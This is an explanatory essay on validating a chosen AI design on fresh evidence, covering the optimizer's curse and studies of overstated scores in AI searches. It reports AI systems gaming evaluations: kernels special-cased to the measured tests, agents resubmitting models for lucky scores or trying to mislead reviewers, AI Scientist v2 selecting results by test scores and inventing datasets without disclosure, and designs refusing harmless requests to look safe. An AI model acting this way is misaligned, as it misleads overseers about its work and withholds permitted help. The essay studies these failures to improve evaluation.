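# Validating a chosen AI design on fresh evidence

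## Why the estimate that picked a design cannot certify it

Validation after selection means finding out how safe an AI system is after someone has picked it from many candidates because it looked safe. This situation is common in AI development. A developer building an agent (an AI system that acts by itself, for instance by running code or sending messages) usually makes many versions, scores them all and keeps the best. Quoting the winning score as evidence that the chosen version is safe is a mistake, because on average that score overstates the version's safety, even when the scoring method is fair to each version taken alone. The overstatement is large when the developer compared many versions and the scoring was rough.

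Suppose a company must choose among 1,000 candidate designs for an agent, which may be systems, configurations or training recipes. Running every design long enough to see how often it does harm would cost too much, so the company uses a predictor, a model that estimates how safe a design is without running it in full. The company picks the design with the lowest estimated failure rate, called the winner. (Many searches instead keep a few finalists and put those through real trials before choosing one.) The company can also afford 3,000 real trials. Each trial gives a real outcome, meaning that somebody runs the design, observes the result and correctly judges whether it failed.

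The company wants to certify the winner, which means showing, with a stated chance of error, that its true failure rate is below a stated limit. The error to avoid is a false pass, in which an unsafe design passes the validation test. Selection evidence is all the data and scores that influenced the choice. Fresh evidence is data that did not influence the choice and that bears on how the winner will behave in use. Before the first trial, the company has only selection evidence.

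### Picking the best score also picks favourable error

Each score is a sum of two parts:

score = true failure rate + error

A design can get the lowest score of 1,000 because it is safe or because the predictor's error happened to lower its score. Usually both contribute, but the company cannot tell how much each did because it knows only the final score, which combines them. The overstatement is the amount by which the winner's score is better than its true performance.

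The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler studied this effect in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse, also known as the winner's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, credits them with the term. Ben-Haim (2019) reprints their first example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst separately estimates the values of three options that each have a true value of exactly zero. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Higher values are better, so the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the recommended option's value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations.

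None of the three estimates is biased. Suppose the company could score its 1,000 designs many times, with new errors each time. Over all the repetitions, the errors on any one design, say number 417, would average out to zero, which is all that "unbiased" means. But number 417 wins mostly when its error is favourable, so over the repetitions it wins, its errors do not average out to zero. The company only quotes the score of a design that won, so the quoted score always comes from a repetition in which that design won.

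The argument also holds without the bell curve. Ben-Haim gives a two-step proof, restated here for failure rates. Call the winner W and the truly safest design B. W's true rate is no lower than B's, since B is the safest, and W's score is no higher than B's, since W won. So the gap, meaning the true rate minus the score, is at least as large for W as for B. B's identity does not depend on the scores, so its gap averages zero if the scores are unbiased. W's gap therefore averages zero or more.

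The overstatement would be zero if one design were so much safer than the rest that it won every time, because its score would then be an unbiased estimate. Smaller differences between the options also shrink the overstatement, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the discrepancy to an error in their simulation. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the corrected overstatement is 0.54, up from the 0.22 originally published. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, up from 0.05. In the one-standard-deviation case, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. A search can therefore usually succeed in finding the best option and still produce a badly inflated estimate for it.

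The winner's curse comes from the part of the error that differs from one design to the next. If the predictor underestimates all 1,000 designs by the same two percentage points, the ranking does not change. Every score, including the winner's, is still two points too low, but selection adds nothing to that error.

### How large the overstatement gets

The size of the effect depends first on how many candidates compete. Let κ_K be the average of the largest of K independent errors, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. It is 0.85 for three candidates, as above. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives about 1.03 for 4 and 1.77 for 16. The lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for 100. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability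 density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.87 for a million. Most of the effect comes with the first hundred candidates, so a company that has already scored 1,000 designs adds relatively little to it by scoring a few hundred more.

If all the designs were equally safe, the overstatement would simply be κ_K times the standard deviation of the errors. Usually some of the spread in the scores is real. Hu and Tang derive the general case, which in the notation used here is

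overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ_K

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across the candidates and h² is the share of the scores' variance that reflects real differences between designs. The reasoning is short. The best of K scores lies, on average, σ × κ_K away from the mean score. Of any such distance only the fraction h² is real, because a score mixes real differences and error in that proportion. The rest is luck. With h² = 1 the scores are perfect and nothing is overstated, and with h² = 0 the winner is no better than a design drawn at random.

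Suppose the candidates' true failure rates have a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the predictor's errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. Variances add, so the variance of the scores is 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, which makes σ 2.5 points and h² 2.25/6.25, or 0.36. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score averages 12 − 2.5 × 3.24, or 3.9%. The overstatement averages 0.64 × 2.5 × 3.24, or 5.2 points, so the winner's true failure rate averages 9.1%. If the limit were 5%, a company that trusted the score would pass a design that fails almost twice as often as the limit allows.

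| Candidates scored | κ_K | Winner's score, on average | Winner's true failure rate, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.9% | 9.1% |

The last column keeps falling, so the search is worth doing. Scoring 1,000 designs finds a safer one than scoring 100, but the real gain is less than 0.7 points, compared with an apparent gain of 1.8 points.

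Halving the predictor's errors, to a standard deviation of 1 point, raises the winner's score from 3.9% to 6.2% but lowers its true failure rate from 9.1% to 8.0%. The company would get a safer design with a worse-looking score, so anyone who compares two search procedures by their winners' scores may well prefer the wrong one.

The formula assumes normal distributions, errors that are independent of the true rates and of one another, and the same error spread for every design. The last assumption seems the most doubtful for AI agents. If the predictor is less accurate on unusual designs, those designs will get more than their share of extreme scores, and the winner will tend to be a design for which the predictor is least reliable. The formula is also hard to apply in practice. The company can compute σ from its list of 1,000 scores, but it cannot compute h² from the list alone, because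 h² depends on how wrong the predictor is.

No predictor can be free of error for every agent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this by construction. For any algorithm that always halts and labels agents safe or unsafe, the paper describes an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the label predicts. Such an agent is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show how often a predictor would err on designs that a company might actually build, so it doesn't rule out a very good predictor.

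### Predictors built to judge other AI systems

Searches of this kind are already part of ordinary AI engineering. Hu and Tang describe a growing class of systems that rewrite their own instructions, memories, tools or programs, score each change on a finite set of tasks, and keep the changes that score better. A more ambitious case is a predictor that people would build to judge other AI systems.

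In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain data and answer questions with probabilities attached but would not act in the world to achieve goals. They foresee three main uses. It could speed up the work of human scientists. It could serve as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. As a guardrail, it could also evaluate an agent's policy during training, suggest safer modifications and flag dangerous edge cases. Finally, it could serve as a research tool "to help more safely build even smarter (superintelligent) AIs". Their plan for superintelligent agents is more tentative. Scientist AI would help human researchers find out whether an assuredly safe design is possible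 and, if it is, how to build one. The system is still in development. In June 2025 Bengio launched an organisation, LawZero, to build it, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it as something that researchers in Montreal were building.

A predictor that can estimate the harm from one design can estimate it for a thousand, and a developer with such a tool would surely be tempted to rank them, although none of these uses involves such a ranking. Applying the optimizer's curse to that ranking is an inference from the statistics, not an argument that Bengio and colleagues make.

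In their later *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) come closer to selection. They allow the software around the predictor to choose among candidate outputs by the predictor's own harm estimates, as long as the criteria are explicit and audited. They also prove a safety theorem that bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose answers, even after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They measure that rise by the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that follow by exact calculation from the predictor's starting assumptions and training data), not by the true frequency of harm in the world. The theorem leaves open whether the data are rich enough to reveal the relevant hazards, and it does not cover harms from "honest but uncoordinated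 mistakes due to lack of data or compute".

The optimizer's curse can arise without deception. The lowest of 1,000 harm estimates can be too low just because the estimates err by different amounts on different designs.

The optimizer's curse could still affect designs chosen with Scientist AI, even though Scientist AI would approximate a Bayesian posterior and Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by posterior averages, which already discount extreme estimates. A predictor would be free of the curse if it computed the posterior exactly, from starting assumptions that matched the world. But Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from, and a real predictor has limited compute and imperfect starting assumptions. A search over many designs will tend to pick the ones that look safe because of those shortcomings. Finding out how much of the curse remains after the discount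 takes evidence other than the predictor's own scores.

### Splitting the evidence

The remedy is sample splitting, which means using one part of the data to choose a design and a separate part to evaluate it. In the example, the company uses the predictor's scores to choose a design and does not use the 3,000 real trials until that choice is final. Any luck the chosen design had with the predictor has no bearing on its luck in the trials, so its failure rate in the trials is an unbiased estimate, just as if the company had considered no other design.

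With the invented numbers above, the winner's score of 3.9% would lead the company to expect about 117 failures in 3,000 trials. A winner with the average true rate of 9.1% would produce about 272, give or take 16, so the trials would clearly distinguish the two rates. Fresh trials remove the part of the error that came from picking the lowest of 1,000 scores. They don't make the winner safer, and they can't correct an error they share with the predictor, such as a judge overlooking the same kind of failure in both.

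The company still has to settle what counts as fresh evidence, how much it needs, and how often it can reuse the same trials. The 3,000 trials would not be fresh if the company had trained its predictor on the same tasks and their outcomes, or if an engineer had glanced at early results before fixing the choice. The amount matters because an unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final versions of self-improving systems on 64 items that had played no part in selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Reuse becomes a problem if the winner fails and the engineers study the failures, change the design, and run the new version on the same 3,000 tasks. This is adaptive reuse, testing again on data whose earlier results have already shaped the design, and it makes the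 tasks partly selection evidence.

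## How far winning scores overstate results in real AI searches

In published AI searches, the gap between the winning score and the result on fresh evidence varies, from about one percentage point at the top of one leaderboard to more than 20 points in some automated searches that scored their candidates on only 16 items. Noise, overfitting and gaming can each produce such a gap.

Noise is luck in a finite sample, and by the optimizer's curse the winning design tends to have had more than its share of good luck. Overfitting comes from reusing the same items. Each round of the search keeps whatever works on those items, until the surviving design suits them better than it suits the task in general. Gaming means that a design scores well without doing what the measure is meant to track, for example by refusing every request to look harmless. This can happen without anyone intending it, because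 the search keeps designs that score high, however they do it.

Scoring the finished winner on new items of the same kind removes the effects of noise and overfitting together, so a drop in the score does not show which of them had inflated it. The history of the search helps separate them, because noise is present from the first choice and shrinks as the number of items grows, while overfitting builds up over the rounds. Gaming can keep inflating the score on any number of new items, because the trick may work on those too. People can detect it by changing the tasks so that the trick no longer works, applying a different measure, or reading what the design did.

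### Leaderboards

A public leaderboard picks a winner from many AI models by their scores on a benchmark, a shared set of tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflated the top score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks and re-ranked the models on each sample to see how much the top score depended on the particular tasks. The estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks.

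Of the 173 models scored on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this winning score is overstated by 0.9 points. That is a small part of the score, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. In the resamples, each of the two leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed model 26%.

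Xu and colleagues also checked their estimates by sample splitting. They ranked the models on one half of a benchmark's tasks, scored them again on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The top model's two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and by 0.73 points once they had subtracted the estimated overstatement. (Half a benchmark is noisier than a whole one, so 2.38 is higher than the error to expect on the full leaderboards.)

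These gaps are modest partly because 500 tasks provide a lot of evidence about each candidate, and partly because all the models face the same tasks, so an easy batch has little effect on the ranking. But the estimates cover only noise. If developers have tuned their models to a benchmark's tasks, the leader's score overstates its performance on new tasks by more than Xu and colleagues estimate.

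### Loops that return to the same items

Hu and Tang studied searches that reuse a small test many times. In their main experiment, a language model does a task by following a written instruction, which starts as a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the same model reads the current instruction and four examples of its own mistakes, then writes four new versions. The search scores these on a fixed selection set. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, it adopts the best new version if it beats the current instruction. After 20 generations, up to 80 candidates have competed on the same items.

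Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the first run. In three of their four settings, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters worked on TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In the fourth, a version with 7 billion parameters worked on TREC. They ran each setting eight times, with different random seeds, for every size of selection set. They measured held-out accuracy on a further 600 items per task that the loop never used. The examples of mistakes also came from a separate pool, so the selection items could influence the search only through the scores.

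| Setting | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The figures are averages for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The overstatement is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction. The overstatement was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three settings and just short of significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

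The Banking77 row is the most worrying. With 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Anyone watching only the loop's own log would have mistaken the rising score for real progress.

Many of the candidates that look like improvements are merely lucky, because most proposals are not real improvements. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

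The same experiment shows noise and overfitting separately. When a loop with 16 items adopted a new instruction in the first generation, before any reuse, the measured gain was too high by 9.1 points on average. A calculation from noise alone, using information from earlier pilot runs, gives 9.0, although in single settings it was off by as much as six points. The current instruction's overstatement, measured relative to the starting instruction's, then grew with reuse, from 7.6 points over the first three generations to 13.6 in the second half of the run. With 256 items, it grew only from 0.0 to 1.7.

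The growth slows, and Hu and Tang suggest this is due to an effect they call lock-in. An instruction that won partly by luck has an inflated score, and later candidates have to beat that score on the same items. This makes the loop more cautious than it would be with new items each time, but it may also keep a mediocre instruction. Hu and Tang say that their runs do not isolate the effect.

### Stronger models and established optimizers

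Results from small models that start from one-sentence instructions might overstate the problem, so Hu and Tang ran the loop again with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a competent starting instruction. They also tested two established tools for improving instructions. GEPA has a language model analyze failures and write new instructions. It returns the instruction that scores best on a validation set, which it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed pool of instructions, then searches among them, using earlier scores to decide what to try next.

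| Search | Task | Apparent / real gain, 16 items | Apparent / real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent start | TREC | 12.5 / −2.2 | 5.4 / 4.3 |
| Loop, competent start | Banking77 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 1.8 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence start | GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
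| GEPA, strong start | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong start | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

The apparent gain is the improvement on the items used for selection. The loop figures average the four runs that Hu and Tang had planned. They added four more after seeing these results, and the findings stayed much the same. Each optimizer figure averages five runs.

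When a search starts from a good design, there is less left to gain, so a larger share of any apparent gain is luck. Starting from a strong design, GEPA with 16 items seemed to improve by 25 points on both tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A company that searches among 1,000 variants of an already well-engineered agent probably faces the same problem.

A small selection set doesn't always produce a worse winner, though. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256, because scoring each candidate on fewer items let it try many more candidates. After 2,250 scoring calls, it had collected 91 programs with the small set and 9 with the large one. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same pool of instructions with either set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. These findings don't discredit GEPA's published results, because the GEPA paper reports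 accuracy on separate test sets rather than validation scores, which can overstate the gains.

### Checking at the end and checking inside the loop

Hu and Tang's final check on 64 unused items was clearly more accurate than the loop's own report. They applied it to 151 runs with 16 selection items, comparing the starting instruction with the one in place after 19 generations. The selection items overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The check cut that error to 5.7 points and took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used. But the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so a 64-item check could not reliably distinguish a typical gain from none. With 128 items, the error was still 4.4 points.

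A confirmation step inside the loop was less successful. Under a rule called select-then-confirm, the loop picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, runs under this rule ended 1.6 points below greedy runs on average. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19), but there was no sign of a benefit. On TREC with the larger model, the rule did significantly worse, by 6.4 points. The final selection scores still overstated accuracy by 10 to 18 points.

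This result comes from reusing the confirming items and is not evidence against sample splitting. Each half contained just eight items, and the loop went back to the same eight for 20 generations, so the confirming half became selection evidence too. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with newly drawn items each time, greedy acceptance at 16 items lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and select-then-confirm avoided that loss. A test that is not used until the search is over also avoids the reuse problem.

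### Searches over agent harnesses

A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control logic. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents revise their own harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7% across three models. They then searched on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best harness and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% before and after the search. The rate rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

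Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution is prone to severe overfitting, but their split supports a weaker claim. The gain on the searched tasks was only about two points, and with 34 tasks and two runs per model, a single attempt changes the score by about 1.5 points. The test therefore could not have distinguished a two-point gain from no gain.

In a more convincing comparison, they gave the original harness five attempts at each task and kept any that passed the task's own checks, which raised the success rate to 82.0%. So when a search evaluates many harnesses on the same tasks, its apparent success may come mostly from repeated attempts. Revising the harness did help in long games, raising Claude Opus 4.8's average score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agents revised the harness separately for each game they were scored on, so this result does not show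 whether the revisions would help in new games.

### Programs that recognise the test

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of gaming, in a field far from safety. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for 22 tasks in Apple's language Metal. The search kept a new kernel if it gave correct results and ran faster on a few measured configurations, such as particular problem sizes. Gallego then tested the final kernel on a configuration the search had not used. The task descriptions asked for code that would work in general, and no prompt encouraged cheating.

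In 53 cases the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of those cases, or 30%, the gain did not carry over. Noise can't account for the large failures, because repeated timings of the same kernel usually differed by less than 1%. Gallego therefore went through the 16 failures one by one:

- Nine kernels had fast code for the measured configurations and slow code for everything else. In one task every measured configuration involved polynomials of degree 2, and Opus 4.7 wrote a special path for degree 2. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original in the search and 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration, which had degree 3.
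- Two kernels gave wrong answers on the held-out configuration. One had been 36.5 times as fast as the original in the search.
- Three used a strategy that suited the measured data, such as evenly spread inputs, and lost most or all of their advantage on other data. Gallego counts these as overfitting.
- Two were real improvements that had no room to show, because the original kernel already ran at the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration.

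The ten scientific tasks come from Gallego's earlier benchmark, *Metal-Sci* (2026), which contains the largest slowdown. GPT-5.5's kernel for a three-dimensional Fourier transform ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the measured sizes but only 0.23 times as fast on the held-out size. On the held-out size, it reached 8.5% of the hardware's limit, while the other two models' kernels reached 42% and 45%, so that size was not unreasonably hard.

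Rules against gaming did not prevent it. The instructions for the polynomial task forbade hard-coding configuration values. Opus 4.7 followed this rule by having its kernel read the degree at run time, but the kernel then branched on that value.

Gaming and overfitting can be hard to tell apart. One of the nine kernels in the first group contains no special branch. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a multiplication routine so that it ran at 2.10 times the original speed in the measured mode, but at 0.34 times in the held-out mode, where it overloaded the processor's registers. Opus 4.7 never mentioned the held-out mode in its written reasoning, so this looks more like overfitting than a deliberate trick. Inspecting the code for suspicious branches would not have caught the problem.

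The 30% figure is rough, because Gallego used one chip and ran each combination of model and task once. It also leaves out some gaming. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels passed because they had code written specifically for it. When Gallego removed the hints and ran those tasks again, one of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original speed on the held-out configuration.

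### Searches for safer systems

The studies closest to the company's problem are searches for AI systems that behave more safely. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a search run by AI agents at Anthropic. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions (sycophancy) and compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, applied them to a small open model and received scores on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks. The agents never saw the test examples, and a further benchmark was hidden from them. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

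The search score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. It is a geometric mean over the benchmarks, so a method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve. Chen and colleagues report winning scores from 26% for sycophancy to 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), after the agents had tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem. The top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the methods still help there, but it is less clear how much of the gain carried over, because Chen and colleagues chart these results as raw scores and not as shares of the gap closed.

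The researchers chose a method for further tests from among the leading ones by score on the hidden benchmark, and they point out that this turned the benchmark into a validation set. For the final test they used Petri, which had played no part in their selection. In Petri, an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better on Petri than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

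For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking lowered the rating to 5.4, and the winner lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), the corresponding ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle-ranked methods therefore delivered nearly all of the benefit, and the winners added little or nothing that the audit could detect. Either luck among methods of similar quality or overfitting to the benchmarks would produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues audited four methods per problem, which leaves open whether the gains stop or just become too small to detect.

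The gains carried over much less well when the agents optimized for a single benchmark. On prompt injection, the winner closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where it did worse than no training. In three larger searches on jailbreaks, each using a different benchmark, the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the distance on the benchmark it was optimized for. On benchmarks they were not optimized for, the winners' average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

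Some of the methods in these jailbreak searches made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues checked for this and rejected the methods that failed. On the HarmBench benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the distance and the accepted ones 28.6%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%. Without the check, the search would have favoured models that were safe mainly because they refused so many requests, harmful or not.

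The agents also tried to exploit noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only the repeated submissions got near the top of a leaderboard, and none became a winning method.

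In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) used an evolutionary search to find better scaffolds, the programs that connect several language-model agents into one system. They scored each scaffold on ability and on safety, testing safety with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, they report running the search for 20 generations on a validation set. On a separate test set, they report that the best scaffolds raised the safety score by 79% on average and by up to 110%, while scores on ordinary tasks held steady or improved. They also say that some scaffolds had gamed the safety score, so they added a measure of refusals.

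The separate test set would not have exposed those scaffolds by itself. A system that refuses everything also refuses new prompts, so its safety score stays the same on fresh items. The company with 1,000 designs faces the same risk. If its winner declined every task, it could complete all 3,000 real trials without causing harm, and the company would certify an agent that does nothing. To catch this, the company has to record whether the agent did the work in each trial, as well as whether it did harm.

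## What makes evidence fresh

The company's 3,000 real trials count as fresh evidence only if they had no influence on the choice, they resemble the situations the winner will meet in use, and the winner behaves in them as it would in use. A test can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Coding tasks that were kept entirely out of the choice are still of little use for validating an agent that will answer customers' emails. Realistic emails don't provide much useful evidence either if the engineers tuned the agent on them.

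### Fixing the choice before anyone opens the test

Before anyone sees a result, the company should fix the winner, the scoring rule and the pass mark, because changing any of them can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the pass mark is 150 failures in 3,000 trials and the winner fails 160 times. The company could put the runner-up through the same trials instead, decide that 15 of the failures were the users' fault, or raise the mark to 170. Any of these might have been reasonable in advance, but once the company has seen the results, the decision depends on them and the trials have become selection evidence.

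Freezing the chosen design means freezing everything that affects its behaviour, including its instructions, tools, settings and filters. Outside evaluators of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, found that this is not always simple. As *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains, a safety filter kept some prompts from reaching the model. In Anthropic's apps, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those prompts, while programs that called Fable 5 directly got a refusal. The evaluators had to decide whether they were testing the model or the whole product. Evidence for a safety claim should usually come from testing the product in the form that users will get.

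The check takes little work. The company gives someone outside the search a dated copy of the scoring rule and pass mark, plus a digital fingerprint of the winning design's files. If the fingerprint still matches when the trials begin, nobody has changed the files.

### How a test leaks into the search

Test evidence leaks most directly when the search for a design uses the test items or near-copies of them, which can happen by accident. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, has a public test set and a semi-private one. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the training puzzles. In a correction to the model's *System Card* (2025), it said that it had trained on the public test puzzles, and it replaced the public test scores with scores on the semi-private set, on which it had not trained.

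Answers can also leak during the test. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, where it may come across the benchmark's answers. When Anthropic rechecked one of Claude Opus 4.6's results, it found 11 more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. With the leaks blocked, the model still solved eight of those 11, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The company can look for this kind of leak by comparing the test items with everything the search used. It should compare meaning as well as wording, because a paraphrased item leaks as much as an exact copy.

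New test items can repeat patterns from the search items if the same generator, whether an AI model, a template or a small group of people, wrote both. If its simulated attackers always give themselves away in their first message, the search will find designs that catch them there, and those designs will pass the test too. A second, independent generator helps to expose this problem. For one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts meant to trick the model into harmful answers came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. OpenAI also built some tests after training had ended. That rules out training on them, although the results could still influence which version a company releases.

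A searcher can learn about a test from aggregate scores without seeing any of its items. Each score that affects the next decision makes the choice of design depend a little on the test. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how strongly automated researchers respond to such scores. They audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. To rule out memorised answers, they invented the task of sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

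For each system, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects and took five candidate experiments from each. They chose the five so that their ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

| Candidate chosen, in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original / reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original / reversed |
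|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% / 43.5% | 82.0% / 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores. When the worst candidate had the best test score, The AI Scientist v2 chose it about half the time. Choosing this way makes some sense because test scores are evidence of quality, but it turns the test into selection evidence. The experiment doesn't show how inflated the reported scores would be in practice, because a complete reversal is much more extreme than the disagreements noise produces.

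A searcher can also change what a test measures, without altering the test itself, by choosing which datasets to use. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, under random names, and asked the systems to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty.

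Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy. They found no sign that either system picked the more flattering one, but the choices were arbitrary. When one of the measures was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with measures of its own. A fixed scoring rule prevents such choices from affecting the result, whatever the reason for them.

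In the leakage experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a legitimate method could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively. Other testers could use the same technique. They did not catch either system training on the test data. Yet four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported scores between 97% and 100%, because the system had made up its own dataset or used only part of the one it had. The finished papers did not always disclose this.

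Readers of a finished paper would have had little chance of noticing any of these problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them in a balanced collection of projects, some with flaws that the researchers had planted. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it missed a third of the cases in which a system had selected results by their test scores.

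### A worked arrangement

Economists have the same problem when they let an AI agent try hundreds of statistical models. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a search that an outsider can check. The agent may edit one script, and a second script that it may not edit scores each attempt on fixed data. Written instructions state the goal and the limits, and a log records every attempt, including failures and crashes.

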